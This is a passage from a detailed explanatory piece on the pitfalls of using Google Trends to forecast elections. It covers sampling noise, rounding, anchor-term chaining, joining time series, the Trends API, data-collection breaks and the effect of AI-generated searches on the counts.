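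But for three days in April 2020, Google returned only zeros in response to dozens of requests for hourly data on "sofa", the most popular of the three words. Sampling error cannot plausibly explain this. Behnen and colleagues found that search volume explained only about half of the differences in reliability, and concluded that there must be other causes that only Google can explain.

Behnen and colleagues also tested whether pairs of downloads could have come from the same distribution. Up to 35% of the pairs failed, depending on the word and period. On one day in April 2020, downloads for "kurzarbeit" showed contradictory trends. The failed tests don't necessarily mean that Google's samples were unrepresentative, since a different peak can shift a whole series up or down, but the user still gets different numbers. They found the inconsistencies particularly large for periods of eight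 months or less, which election forecasters usually need.

Large patterns can remain visible despite the noise. In *Setting trends with google*, Springer, Strzelecki and colleagues (2025) repeated a request about hay fever in Germany. The curves differed, but each showed a clear seasonal rise and fall. Elections are often decided by differences much smaller than those between hay fever season and winter.

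Smaller places have noisier data. Eichenauer, Indergand and colleagues found in *Obtaining consistent time series from Google Trends* (2021) that sampling noise can be substantial. Their earlier working paper, *Constructing Daily Economic Sentiment Indices Based on Google Trends* (2020), warns about this noise, especially in small countries and American states. They also found that daily data miss long-run trends and disagree with weekly and monthly data for the same term. Their free software package, trendecon, repeats the sampling and reconciles the different series.

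### Lucky samples and published results

Sampling error can also mislead readers if researchers mostly publish the results that worked. Ale, Islam and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of this in *When Samples Shape Significance*. They re-downloaded the Google Trends data for each of 24 papers from leading economics journals on 40 different days. They repeated the original calculations with each download, producing 3,640 new estimates.

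Of the results in the original papers, 85% were statistically significant at the 5% level, compared with 55% of the new estimates. The t-statistic, which divides an estimated effect by its standard error, fell by 31% on average. About 9% of the new estimates had the opposite sign from the original. If the original downloads had been ordinary samples, about half of the new t-statistics should have been smaller than the originals, but 70% were.

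Ale and colleagues conclude that the original samples were often lucky. This can happen without anyone cheating, because a researcher whose one download shows a strong effect is more likely to write a paper, and a journal is more likely to accept it. The results were also less robust for papers that used several requests, which gave researchers more choices.

Changes in how Google collects data may also explain part of the decline, since the original researchers downloaded their data up to a decade earlier. Djorno and colleagues, for example, saw zeros rise from 64% to 87% of the values for the same flu-related searches in ten weeks of 2024. Noisier data would weaken the results even if the original samples had not been lucky.

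Eleven of the 24 papers had significant results in every download, and eight accounted for most of the lost significance. The t-statistics fell most in papers with daily data, but there were only two of these. *Evaluating single-sample Google Trends research studies* repeated four published analyses with 130 samples each. Some results changed only slightly, and others were significantly different.

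### New Zealand's cannabis referendum

In October 2020, New Zealanders voted on whether to legalize recreational cannabis. Jacques Raubenheimer, a biostatistician at the University of Sydney, and his colleagues used the vote to compare different ways of forecasting with Google Trends. They counted searches that contained "cannabis", "referendum" and "yes", and searches that contained "no" instead of "yes", and used the "no" share as their forecast. They made their predictions on October 20, after voting had ended but before the first results came out on October 30. The NZ Herald reported these figures:

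| Method | Forecast for "no" |
|---|---|
| Daily data from the public website, whole voting period | 51.4% |
| 500 combined samples from a restricted research version of Google Trends | 51.8% |
| Hourly data, mean | 49% |
| Hourly data, median | 60% |
| Actual result | 51.17% |

Another forecast from daily data reached 55.4%. Raubenheimer trusted the forecast from 500 samples more because it had a smaller margin of error. But the choice between the mean and the median moved the hourly forecast by 11 points, more than enough to change the predicted winner. The height of the spikes doesn't affect the median, so it can differ greatly from the mean when much of the searching happens in a few busy hours.

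The team had decided that an error of up to 2 points would count as a good prediction. In such a close referendum, a guess of 50% would also have met that standard. The study is therefore more useful as a comparison of methods than as evidence that searches predict votes. Raubenheimer compared choosing just one data source or period to playing a lottery.

The researchers submitted their paper before the results were known, so that a wrong forecast would have the same chance of publication as a right one. They did not accuse earlier researchers of publishing selectively. Other election forecasters could easily submit their papers before the results too.

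### Privacy noise and the Bondi attack

Some of the movement in the index comes from privacy noise, the small random changes Google adds to protect searchers, rather than from sampling. For a term that almost nobody uses, these changes can make it look as if there were searches when there were none.

This led to conspiracy theories after the terrorist attack at Bondi Beach in Sydney on December 14, 2025. Social media users shared Google Trends graphs that seemed to show spikes in searches for one attacker's name, Naveed Akram, in Israel, Iran and the United States before the attack. Some concluded that he must be an Israeli agent. Silk reports that Google told AAP the spikes were not evidence of searches on a specific date or in a specific country.

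Scaling exaggerates the noise. If nobody searches for a name all month, and the noise adds the equivalent of one search on one day, that day can get a score of 100 as the peak. The same change would not be noticeable for a name with 1,000 searches a day. In Startup Daily's *How misinterpreting Google Trends data led to Bondi conspiracy theories* (2025), Raubenheimer, who led the New Zealand study, describes the typical pattern as zeros or near-zeros with a few isolated spikes. Many of the shared graphs covered only Tel Aviv, and the variation is worse for such a small area.

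There may have been some real searches too, since other people have the same name, including a Pakistani footballer, Muhammad Naveed Akram. Google can also assign searches to the wrong country when their traffic passes through another one. Because short-term graphs use the viewer's local time, people who shared screenshots just after the attack could easily misjudge when a search had happened.

A forecaster who requests data on a minor candidate alone in a small state might see the same zeros and spikes, and mistake a spike for a surge of support. Adding a well-known rival to the request will usually hide the spikes, but it may also hide real searches for the minor candidate.

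In small regions, sampling error is large even for the leading candidates. Suppose Google's national sample contains 10,000 searches a day for two American presidential candidates, who each get half. The standard error of a candidate's share is 0.5 points nationally. Wyoming has about 0.17% of the population, so it would contribute about 17 of these searches, with a standard error of 12 points. On many days, the candidate with less search interest in Wyoming would appear to be well ahead there.

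### Averaging repeated downloads

The usual remedy is to download the same request several times and average the results. If the samples are independent and the term appears k times in each, averaging m downloads reduces the relative standard error to about 1/√(mk). A target error of e therefore requires about 1/(k·e²) downloads. For an error of 5%, a term that appears 200 times in each sample needs two downloads, but a term that appears 20 times needs 20.

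In *Simulating the inconsistencies of Google Trends data*, Cebrián and Domenech tested averaging on artificial data with known true values. They created two terms with the same seasonal pattern, one appearing about 200 times per period in the sample and the other about 20 times. The average of ten downloads for the more common term had a correlation of 0.997 with the true values. For the rarer term, even the average of 20 downloads was less accurate. The formula predicts this because ten downloads of the common term contain about 2,000 searches per period, while 20 downloads of the rarer term contain only about 400.

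The number of downloads needed depends on the request. Cebrián and Domenech cite one study that took 24 downloads for "jobs" and found correlations of at least 0.99 between them. They cite another that took 50 for "Chevrolet" and found standard deviations above 15%. Researchers who forecast German elections have used ten. According to Djorno and colleagues, Cebrián and Domenech proposed a measure in 2024 for deciding how many samples a request needs.

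A forecaster can also estimate the error that remains after averaging. If a candidate's search share has a standard deviation of 3 points across ten independent downloads, the standard error of the average is 3/√10, or about 0.9 points. It is best to calculate the share within each download before averaging, because every download has its own scale.

Averaging repeated downloads improves accuracy only if they come from different samples. Google stores each answer for 24 hours and draws a new sample after midnight Coordinated Universal Time, according to Djorno and colleagues. Someone who repeats a request twenty times in an afternoon may therefore get twenty copies of the same file. Their average would be no more accurate than a single copy, and the lack of variation would make the data seem far more reliable than they are. For this reason, Ale and colleagues downloaded their data on 40 different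 days.

Collecting twenty new samples can take twenty days, but a forecaster who wants to use Sunday's searches for a Tuesday vote has only a day or two. Some researchers have found ways to force Google to draw a new sample sooner. It is simpler to combine searches from more days. If each day contributes 400 searches split evenly between two candidates, a week contributes 2,800, and the standard error falls from 2.5 points to 0.9. But a late change in support will take longer to show.

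Averaging also changes the scale of a series. In the simulation, the rarer term's values ranged from 18 to 100 in a single download, but only from 27.1 to 81.3 in the average of 20. By chance, the peak falls in different periods in different downloads, so no period averages 100. A forecaster who adds today's single download to an averaged series could see a jump caused by the difference in scale rather than by voters.

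For rare terms, *Of babies, bathwater, and big data* recommends taking the median of the samples, because one extreme spike can distort the mean. But if more than half of the samples show 0 for a minor candidate, the median will be 0 even if people are searching for that candidate.

Some errors remain no matter how many samples a forecaster collects. If Google replaces low values with 0 in half of the downloads, the average will be too low. Privacy noise may average out if Google generates new noise for each download, but Google does not explain how the noise works. Because the index cannot go below 0, random changes to a value near 0 might push the average up. Breaks in Google's data collection affect every later download in the same way. More downloads also will not show whether the people searching for a candidate intend to vote for them.

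### Combining and smoothing searches

Djorno and colleagues reduce the noise without waiting for more samples. They first group rare search terms whose popularity rises and falls together, and request each group as one search. In Tennessee, "cold virus", "high fever" and "symptoms of pneumonia" had zeros in 96%, 63% and 86% of weeks. The combined search had zeros in only 40%. Adding up the three separate series left zeros in 60%, because Google had already removed many of the small values.

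They then fit the noisier series with splines, flexible curves that follow the general movement of the data and smooth out much of the jitter. They use only past values, as a real forecaster would have to. Finally, they remove long-term trends.

They tested the method on weekly flu hospitalizations in the United States between October 2022 and April 2024, forecasting one week ahead. The baseline was a model that used only past hospitalizations. The table shows how much the mean squared error changed when they added search data.

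| Search data added | National | States |
|---|---|---|
| Unprocessed | +54% | +22% |
| Grouped | −49% | −10% |
| Grouped and smoothed | −55% | −21% |
| Grouped, smoothed and detrended | −58% | −24% |

Grouping produced most of the national improvement, and smoothing helped more in the states, where the samples are smaller. The national result of 58% is less certain than it looks, because it rests on 80 weeks and the improvement was significant in only one of two statistical tests. The unprocessed data may also have performed poorly because the researchers chose its predictors from a much larger pool of individual terms, so some probably matched past hospitalizations by chance.

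Election forecasters could group different spellings of each candidate's name. Smoothing daily shares could also help, although too much smoothing would hide a late swing. Removing trends is less suitable because estimating vote shares requires the level of each candidate's search interest as well as its short-term changes. Election forecasters also have fewer chances to tune their methods, since they may wait years for the next result, while flu forecasters get new hospital figures every week.

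## Rounding, and how separate requests are put on one scale

Google rounds every index value to a whole number. This loses information even when the sample is large, and minor candidates lose the most.

Suppose a celebrity enters the race between A and B. In the earlier example, search interest in A was 0.050% on Monday and 0.060% on Tuesday, and interest in B was 0.025% and 0.020%. Search interest in the celebrity peaks at 3%, 50 times A's peak. Google sets that peak to 100, which puts A and B near the bottom of the scale.

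| | Monday | Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| A before rounding | 1.67 | 2.00 |
| A's index | 2 | 2 |
| B before rounding | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| B's index | 1 | 1 |
| B's true share of searches for A and B | 33% | 25% |
| B's share calculated from the index | 33% | 33% |

B's share fell by 8 percentage points, but the index shows no change, and its figure for Monday is correct only by chance. An index of 1 can stand for anything from 0.5 to 1.5, and an index of 2 for anything from 1.5 to 2.5. When B's index is 1 and A's is 2, B's share could therefore be anywhere from 17% to 50%, which would be a tie.

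### How large the rounding error can be

If one candidate has a rounded index of 5 and another has 50, the true ratio of their searches is between 4.5/50.5 and 5.5/49.5, or between 0.089 and 0.111, rather than exactly 0.1. In a more extreme example from *Aggregating Google Trends* (2017), a term with an index of 100 could be anywhere from 66 to 201 times as popular as a term with an index of 1. The paper's remedy is to compare each term with several others and combine the results.

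For a search share with two candidates, there is a simple limit:

largest rounding error, in percentage points = 50 / (sum of the two index values)

The worst case occurs when one value is half a point too high and the other half a point too low. With values of 5 and 50, the share can be wrong by 0.9 points. With 2 and 1, it can be wrong by 16.7. To keep the error below one point, the two values must add up to more than 50 on the day in question. (With three or more candidates, the error can be slightly larger.)

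A debate can cause as much rounding error as a celebrity. Suppose search interest in the front-runner is ten times its usual level on the night of a debate. The front-runner's index is then 100 on that day and about 10 on ordinary days. A rival with a twentieth of the front-runner's searches would have 0.5 on an ordinary day, which Google could report as 0 or 1 depending on tiny fluctuations. The rival's search share would jump between 0% and 9%, although the true figure is 4.8%. If the forecaster requests the ordinary days without the debate, the rival's index rises to about 5 and the problem mostly disappears.

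Rounding errors partly cancel out over many days if the unrounded values vary by more than a point or so. They don't cancel for a candidate whose index is always below 0.5, because every value is rounded to 0. Averaging repeated downloads helps only a little. If the candidate's unrounded index is 0.4 and sampling error typically moves it by 0.1, about one download in six will show a 1. The average will be around 0.16, less than half the true value.

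### Linking requests with an anchor term

If the celebrity isn't running, the forecaster can simply leave the name out. Otherwise the forecaster needs all three candidates on one scale without losing A and B to rounding. The usual solution is an anchor term, which is a term included in several requests so that their scales can be converted into one. The requests must cover the same place and period. The conversion is:

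value on request 1's scale = value in request 2 × (anchor's value in request 1 / anchor's value in request 2)

A good anchor is close enough in popularity to the terms on both sides that none of the values is very small. Suppose that a senator who is not running has a peak search interest of 0.4%. The forecaster makes three requests:

| Request | Peak values |
|---|---|
| Celebrity and senator | 100 and 13 |
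| Senator and A | 100 and 15 |
| A and B | 100 and 42 |

A's peak is 15% of the senator's, and the senator's is 13% of the celebrity's. A's peak is therefore 0.15 × 0.13, or 1.95%, of the celebrity's, compared with a true figure of 2%. The forecaster then multiplies all the values from the last request by 0.0195, so A gets 1.62 on Monday and 1.95 on Tuesday, and B gets 0.82 and 0.64. B's share of the searches for A and B now falls from 33.6% to 24.8%, which almost exactly matches the true fall.

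The anchor doesn't have to be a politician, and its popularity doesn't have to be stable. If the senator is in the news on Tuesday, the conversion still works because searches for the senator rise in both requests.

### How errors build up along a chain

The example links A to the celebrity through the senator, and each link adds rounding error. When two terms have peaks of 100 and 10, the 100 is exact by definition, but the 10 stands for a value between 9.5 and 10.5, so the upper bound is 1.105 times the lower. Three such links reach a term a thousand times less popular than the first, for which a direct comparison would return 0. The upper bound is then 1.105³, or about 1.35, times the lower.

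These bounds are worst cases, in which all three values are off by half a point in the same direction. If the rounding errors are random and unrelated, the typical error of the whole chain is about 5%.

More links can make a chain more accurate, because each link compares terms that are closer in popularity. But with too many links, the small errors add up. The table shows this for a chain between two terms whose peaks differ by a factor of 1,000.

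| Number of links | Smaller peak in each request | Upper bound divided by lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1, reported as 0 | no usable estimate |
| 2 | about 3 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 10 | 1.35 |
| 7 | 37 | 1.21 |
| 10 | 50 | 1.22 |
| 66 | 90 | 2.1 |

West calculated the best spacing. Let c be the smaller peak divided by the larger in each request, and r the ratio between the two ends of the chain, here 1/1,000. The bounds of a single link are about 1 + 0.01/c times apart, and the chain needs ln(1/r)/ln(1/c) links. Together these give:

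ln(upper bound / lower bound) ≈ 0.01 × ln(1/r) / (c × ln(1/c))

This is smallest when c × ln(1/c) is largest, at c = 1/e, or about 0.37. Each anchor should therefore be a little more than a third as popular as the next, however far apart the two ends are. Even for terms that differ by a factor of ten million, the upper bound of an ideal chain is at most 55% higher than the lower bound.

### Google Trends Anchor Bank

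West's free software, Google Trends Anchor Bank, automates this process. It first builds a bank of anchors ranging from very popular to very rare, then uses it to find a suitable anchor for any new term.

To build his bank, West selected 100 foods and dishes from the 2,000 that web pages mentioned most often. He added six very common searches that people use to reach websites, including "facebook", which was probably the most popular search on Google. He sorted these anchors by how often web pages mentioned them, as a rough guide to how often people search for them. The software then requested them in overlapping groups of five, first to fifth, second to sixth, and so on, which took about a hundred requests.

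Within each request, the software calculates the ratio between the peaks of every pair of terms. It discards a pair if either peak is below 10, because rounding makes such a ratio unreliable. The remaining pairs form a network, which may contain many routes from a rare dish to "facebook", some with much tighter bounds than others.

The software finds the best route as a navigation app does, by computing the shortest path. The length of each link is the logarithm of the ratio of its upper bound to its lower bound. The bounds multiply along a chain, so these logarithms add up.

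The software can then improve the bank in a second round by keeping only anchors spaced at a ratio of about 1/e and requesting neighboring ones again in pairs. In each pair, one peak is exactly 100, so only the other is rounded.

To place a new term, the software uses a binary search, which rules out about half of the remaining anchors with each request. It first requests the term together with an anchor from the middle of the bank. If neither peak is more than ten times the other, it stops and uses that anchor. If the term is much less popular than the anchor, the software tries the middle of the less popular half. If the term is much more popular, it tries the middle of the more popular half.

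West tested this on 200 Bavarian towns and needed an average of two requests per town. For 100 soccer clubs, the average was 1.44, and most clubs needed only one. The towns' popularity spanned five orders of magnitude, but even the least popular got a detailed curve. Searches for Rottach-Egern, a lakeside resort, seemed to jump suddenly in one week of the summer in the raw data, but rose gradually in the calibrated series.

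An anchor bank is valid for only one place and one period. A forecaster who wanted a separate bank for each American state would need about 5,000 requests before looking up any candidate, and would have to start again for a different period. Most elections don't need this, because the candidates themselves can serve as anchors. In a ten-candidate primary, for example, a forecaster could request the six most popular candidates together, and then the sixth with the other four.

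Researchers should also calculate shares from the whole calibrated series, not just from the peaks that the software uses to rank its anchors. Otherwise, a candidate with a scandal on one day could seem more popular than a rival with twice as many searches overall.

West's bounds cover rounding but not sampling error, which can be much larger. Suppose an anchor's peak comes from a single day with 100 sampled searches. The standard error of that peak is 10% in each request. If Google draws separate samples for the two requests, the conversion factor has a standard error of about 14%. Rounding a peak of 37 causes an error of at most 1.4%, so the software could report narrow bounds around a figure that is quite wrong. Repeating the requests reduces the sampling error, as does using the anchor's total over the whole period instead of its peak. With 100 sampled searches on each of 90 days, using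 the total lowers the conversion factor's standard error to about 1.5%.

### Joining different periods

The same problem arises over time. Google Trends gives daily values for at most nine months per request, so a daily series covering two years needs at least three requests, each with its own scale.

Forecasters who only need daily search shares can avoid this problem by including all the candidates in every request. They can then calculate the shares for each period separately and put them in one series without converting anything. Forecasters do need to join requests to see whether interest in a single candidate has grown since last year, or to add up searches over a data window that spans two requests.

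The simplest method uses one shared day. If the first request ends on a day with a value of 40, and the second begins on the same day with a value of 80, the forecaster multiplies everything in the second request by 0.5. But any error in that day's values affects every later value. If the values are 2 and 5, the correct factor could be anywhere between 0.27 and 0.56 because of rounding alone. If the first value is 0, every later value becomes 0.

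A longer overlap is more reliable because errors on individual days partly cancel out. *Asymmetric Bidirectional Predictive Dynamics in Google Search and COVID-19 Time Series* (2026) builds a daily series from September 2019 to December 2024 by joining 250-day pieces that overlap by 45 days. That takes about ten pieces and nine joins.

Suppose Google samples 100 searches for a term each day and draws a new sample for every request. If each join relies on a single day of overlap, its scaling factor has a standard error of about 14%, and after nine joins the last piece will typically be off by about 40% relative to the first. With 45-day overlaps, the error is about 2% per join and 6% after nine joins. The overlap should include days with plenty of searches, because 45 days of zeros and ones, from before the candidate was widely known, would be of little use.

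Fang, Burger and colleagues (2020), in *The Role of Time, Weather and Google Trends*, wanted daily search data for 2016 and 2017 to help predict when Dutch people would answer a health survey. For each of ten search terms, they made 974 requests of 244 days each, moving the period forward by one day at a time, so neighboring requests shared 243 days. For each neighboring pair, they divided the total search values for the shared days in the earlier request by the total for the same days in the later one. They then multiplied these ratios together to convert every request to the scale of the first.

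Most of the random errors in the chain of 973 joins cancel rather than accumulate, because almost every value in a request appears in the factors for two neighboring joins, once in the numerator's sum and once in the denominator's. Fang and colleagues also reduced sampling error by averaging the 244 values that the method gives for every date.

This method is less useful to someone forecasting an election next week. Most of the 244 values for a date come from requests that end after that date, and the forecaster can't make those requests yet. On the eve of the election, the most recent day would have only one value, so the estimates for the last few days, which matter most, would be the noisiest.

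In *Knitting Multi-Annual High-Frequency Google Trends to Predict Inflation and Consumption*, Bleher and Dimpfl (2022) use regressions to join data from separate requests. Their algorithm can produce any number of comparable series covering several years, with values for every month, week, day, hour or minute. They checked its accuracy against older datasets from Google.

Even with long overlaps, a joined series can slowly drift from the true trend. Weekly and monthly values can correct this, because one request can cover five years of weeks or the whole period since 2004 in months. Suppose the weekly index is 50 in one week and 100 in the next, while the daily values average 80 in the first week and 60 in the second because they come from different requests. The forecaster multiplies the first week's daily values by 50/80 and the second week's by 100/60. Each week's daily values then average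 to its weekly index, so errors don't accumulate from one join to the next.

The disadvantage is that each week's daily values depend on a single weekly number. If that number is 2, rounding can make the whole week up to 33% too high or 20% too low relative to the peak. Neighboring weeks also have different factors, which may create an artificial jump between the last day of one week and the first day of the next. The final week of a campaign is a particular problem because it isn't over when the forecaster needs the data.

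Eichenauer and colleagues use a more sophisticated version in their software. Their function *ts_gtrends_mwd* downloads daily, weekly and monthly data and combines them with the Chow-Lin method, a standard technique economists use, for example, to estimate monthly figures from quarterly ones. The daily series determines the short-term movements, and the weekly and monthly series determine the long-term trend.

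However, when a user enters several search terms, the function requests each one separately and puts each on its own scale. Each candidate's series would be consistent over time, but dividing one series by the sum of the two would not give a search share. The forecaster would first have to link the two series with a request that includes both candidates.

### The Google Trends API

Much of this work would be unnecessary if Google used the same scale for every request, as its Trends API does. Google announced the API, which lets programs download data directly, on July 24, 2025, as an early test version (alpha) for a limited number of users.

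The API provides daily, weekly, monthly and yearly data for countries and regions within them. A forecaster can request one term today and another tomorrow and compare them directly. Users can compare dozens of terms and add the latest days to a series without downloading the rest again. Search Engine Journal's *Google Trends API Alpha* reports that Google's sample responses included a scaled value and a separate field called "search_interest", neither of which is a count.

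Few people can use the Google Trends API. Google planned to admit the first testers around mid-September 2025 and to "start very small", according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google To Begin Approving The First Google Trends API Applications*. Google gives priority to applicants who know what they want to do with the data, can start soon and will provide feedback. PPC Land's *Google opens alpha testing for new Trends API targeting developers and journalists* reported that the application form has special provisions for university and government research, so academic forecasters may have a reasonable chance of getting access.

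More than a year later, the API was still in alpha. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Google Trends*, reported in mid-September that access remained restricted and that Google had published neither prices nor a general release date. People without access still have to use the website or unofficial tools. One of the most popular of these tools, the Python library pytrends, has been archived since April 2025. Methods that need hundreds of requests are therefore inconvenient to use.

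Users with access to the API no longer need anchor terms or have to join data from short periods, because a heavily searched celebrity or a spike during a debate doesn't change the scale of the other values. Google hasn't said how precisely the API reports very small values, or whether it still replaces some of them with 0, so searches for minor candidates may still be hard to measure.

Sampling error probably remains too, because a consistent scale would not make a small sample larger. An older Google API for health researchers also used sampled data, and its guide warned of "some variance between similar requests", as *Infodemiologists Beware* notes.

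The API's data end two days before the request, so on the Monday before a Tuesday election the latest available day is Saturday. The data also go back only 1,800 days, just under five years. In December 2026, that includes the 2024 American presidential election but not the 2020 one. Anyone testing a forecasting method on several presidential elections still needs the website's older data.

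## How the searching public and Google's data change between elections

Testing a forecasting method on past elections is useful only if searches relate to votes in much the same way in the next election. The American presidential candidate with the most searches won the most votes in three consecutive elections, but not in 2016.

Google had a similar problem with Google Flu Trends, which it launched in 2008 to estimate the spread of influenza from 45 search queries before the official figures came out. Its accuracy declined, partly because news of an outbreak led healthy people to look up symptoms, as Moon and Barlev (2026) explain. Google retired the service in 2015, according to Rijo.

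An unusual candidate or a burst of news can disrupt the relationship between searches and votes. The relationship can also change because different people start using Google or because Google changes what it counts.

### Voters who don't search and searchers who can't vote

Nearly all Americans now use Google, according to Moon and Barlev, but it reaches a much smaller share of people in some other countries. Just over 63% of the world's population used the internet in 2022. *Infodemiologists Beware* lists Google's share of the search market in 30 countries in June of that year. It was 87% in the United States, 90% in Germany, 76% in Japan, 70% in South Korea and less than 4% in China.

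Voters who don't search on Google distort search shares only if they vote differently from those who do. Suppose parties A and B each have half the vote, and their supporters are equally curious. B's supporters are younger, and 95% of them use Google, compared with 80% of A's. A's search share is then 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.95), or 45.7%.

A forecaster could compare this with the result and add 4.3 points to A's search share next time. But if 90% of A's supporters use Google by the next election, A's search share will rise to 48.6% without any change in its support. The old correction would then give A 52.9%, and the forecaster would wrongly predict a comfortable win.

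How often people use Google depends on their age and economic status, and the mix of users keeps changing. Pollsters correct for unrepresentative samples by giving more weight to underrepresented groups. Hölzl and colleagues point out that this is impossible with Google Trends, because it contains no information about individual searchers.

Search interest in science has fallen in many countries over the past 20 years. People may have become less curious about science, but Moon and Barlev suggest that the decline could also have occurred because early internet users were unusually interested in science and technology, and their searches now make up a smaller part of the total. A party popular with those early users could seem to be in decline for the same reason.

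Yandex is more popular than Google in Russia. Russians who choose an American search engine may be more critical of the government than those who don't, so the signs of dissent that researchers found in Google searches may overstate how common dissent is.

Google also counts searches by people who can't vote, such as teenagers, tourists and foreign residents, while citizens who vote from abroad appear in the data for the country where they live. Suppose eligible voters split their searches evenly between two candidates, but people who can't vote make 20% of the searches, and 80% of theirs are for one candidate, a former television star. The star's search share will be 56%. A later candidate who is equally popular with voters but unknown to teenagers won't have that advantage.

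### Autocomplete and better location data

In 2008, Google introduced autocomplete, which suggests ways to finish a query as the user types. The suggestions come partly from other people's searches, so earlier searches can cause later ones. Hölzl and colleagues warn that this makes it difficult to compare searches from before and after 2008.

Autocomplete could exaggerate small differences between candidates. For example, 10% of all candidate searches might come from people who type something general, like "election", and click on the first name Google suggests. If Google always suggests the leading candidate, someone with 52% of the other searches would get 56.8% of the total. If that candidate slipped to 48% of the other searches, Google would suggest the rival instead, and the candidate's share of the total would drop to 43.2%. A 4-point drop in the other searches would therefore lower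 the candidate's total share by almost 14 points.

The real effect is probably much smaller, because Google also bases its suggestions on the user's location and previous searches. It removes suggestions that violate its policies, so some popular queries never get this boost.

In 2011, Google improved how it identified where searches come from. This matters most for forecasts of individual states or districts. If Google had previously assigned some searches from New Jersey to New York, for example, search shares in both states could change in 2011 even if nobody searched differently.

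Google may also have revised its older data. A 2019 study by Algan and colleagues found large jumps in searches for several terms, including "pregnancy", at the beginning of 2011. When Moon and Barlev repeated the requests years later, the jumps were gone. Data for the 2008 election downloaded today may therefore differ from what a forecaster would have seen in 2008, and a method that works on the revised data might not have worked at the time.

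Google's data for the most recent days may also come from a different sample than its older data. In September 2025, Google's help page described two separate samples, one covering the past seven days and the other covering 2004 until 72 hours before the request. A forecaster who tests a method on old elections uses the second sample, but may have to rely on the first for a forecast made in the final week. Google had removed this description by April 2026, and it is unclear whether it still keeps the samples separate.

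### The collection changes of 2016 and 2022

Google states on its Trends graphs that it improved its data collection on January 1, 2016, and again on January 1, 2022. The graphs also have a note for January 2017. Google doesn't explain what it changed.

Springer and colleagues found that the topics for organ donation, indoor tanning and Apple shifted suddenly around the end of 2016, although the search term "organ donation" showed no such sharp drop. Moon and Barlev noticed that the topic for psychological stress fell worldwide around the same time and recovered only toward the end of 2018, while searches for "stress" or "stressed" did not fall. The dates don't quite match Google's notes, so these shifts may have a different cause. They overlap with the 2017 elections in France and Germany, so a forecaster who uses topics for those elections should check them against searches for the candidates'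 names.

By luck, there is better evidence about 2022. In June of that year, Pieter Myburgh of the University of Johannesburg used the Google Health Trends API, a restricted service for researchers, to download data on 421 topics in 30 countries for another project. In July, Google switched the service to what it called "a more comprehensive sample of search requests" and replaced all the data from January 1, 2022, onward. Myburgh downloaded everything again four days later and compared the two versions in *Infodemiologists Beware*.

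The median correlation between the old and new data was about 0.96 in each year from 2019 to 2021, but only 0.26 in the first months of 2022. A computer program that looked for unusually large differences found 79% of them in 2022, though that year made up only 12% of the weeks. The new value was higher in about three-quarters of these 2022 cases.

Myburgh had only one download from before the change, so some of the differences are due to sampling variation. Correlations also tend to be lower over a few months than over a whole year, because shorter periods include fewer seasonal ups and downs. But sampling affected the earlier years too, and the two versions agreed well there, so most of the break is probably real. He did not test the public website. Google marks the same date there, which suggests a similar change but doesn't show how large it was. Springer and colleagues cite a 2024 study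 of the January 2022 change, in which Liu found errors such as search data for words before they were coined.

A break like this doesn't change search shares if it raises every candidate's figure by the same percentage. But a more comprehensive sample might raise minor candidates' figures by a larger percentage, by picking up searches that the old one had missed. If the front-runner's figure rises from 100 to 110 and a minor candidate's from 5 to 7.5, the minor candidate's search share increases from 4.8% to 6.4%. Someone comparing the American elections of 2020 and 2024, or the German ones of 2021 and 2025, could mistake that increase for growing support.

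Google doesn't mark every change. Djorno and colleagues suspect that another update caused the lasting rise in zeros in their flu data in early 2024. The rise came during the American presidential primaries, when searches for minor candidates in small states were already close to the threshold below which Google reports 0.

### When people search more for other things

The total number of searches also changes between elections. If people search more for recipes, football and everything else, a candidate's index falls even if just as many people look up the candidate. Here is an example with two elections four years apart, compared in one request:

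| | First election | Second election |
|---|---|---|
| All sampled searches on the day | 1,000,000 | 1,500,000 |
| Searches for A | 600 | 600 |
| Searches for B | 400 | 400 |
| Index for A | 100 | 67 |
| Index for B | 67 | 44 |
| A's true search share | 60% | 60% |

The search share is still 60%, because the total cancels out, but a forecaster who looked only at A's index would conclude that interest in A had fallen by a third.

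In general, the index changes by this factor:

new index / old index = growth in searches for the candidate / growth in all searches

If the total grows by 10% a year and searches for the candidate stay constant, the index will be 32% lower after four years.

This is why the drop in searches about voting before the 2012 election was hard for Stephens-Davidowitz to interpret. He could not have determined from the national index alone whether fewer people planned to vote or people were just using Google more for other things.

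The total doesn't cancel out perfectly when a forecaster adds up the index over several days. Moon and Barlev note that averaging the index gives every period the same weight, even if people searched more in some periods than in others. In the example from the first section, A had 1,700 of the 2,350 searches for the two candidates on Monday and Tuesday, or 72.3%. The index values for the two days add up to 183 for A and 75 for B, which gives A 70.9%. A's share is lower in the index because Tuesday, A's better day, counts the same as Monday even though people made twice as many searches on Tuesday. Daily totals normally vary much less than this, so the error should be small.

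Google now handles more than 5 trillion searches a year, according to its marketing site, Think with Google, and its AI features are adding to the total. Google's head of search, Reid (2025), reported in *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks* that people were searching more than ever. According to the technology site Gadget Hacks, AI Overviews, the generated answers above the search results, increased usage in an internal Google experiment. The increase was more than 10% in large markets such as the United States and India, for the kinds of queries where the overviews appear.

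If half of all searches increased by 10% and searches for candidates stayed the same, every candidate's index would fall by about 5%. This makes it risky to compare a candidate's 2026 index with their 2022 index.

### AI search and chatbots

AI Mode, a chatbot-like version of Google Search, could also affect the number of searches for each candidate. It splits a question into subtopics and runs many searches to answer it. The marketing agency Assertive Media cites research that found an average of 9 to 11 such searches per question. If Google counted them, one voter's question about a candidate could look like searches by ten people.

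Google says it doesn't count them. This exclusion was not on its help page in September 2025 but was there by April 2026. Google may have changed its filters in between, or it may only have started to mention what it was already doing.

Assertive Media suspects that some of the searches get through anyway. As evidence, it points to the search term "seo" (search engine optimization), whose index rose almost vertically to a record high in 2025 and 2026 after two decades of slow movement. But the agency did not measure how many of those searches came from AI, and "seo" is a poor test because people in that industry routinely use automated tools to search for it. Most of AI Mode's own searches are also so long and specific that nobody repeats them, and Google says it removes searches made by very few people.

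Some researchers accept the exclusion. *Analyzing and modeling public interest in fishery resources*, a 2026 paper on Japan, says Google's AI products are unlikely to directly affect the data. Its data end in 2023, before AI Mode existed, so an error on this point would matter little to its results. A forecaster of a 2026 election must rely on Google's filters much more. The exclusion also covers only Google's own products. Another company's AI agent can open a browser and search Google much as a person would, and outsiders can't check how many of these searches Google filters out.

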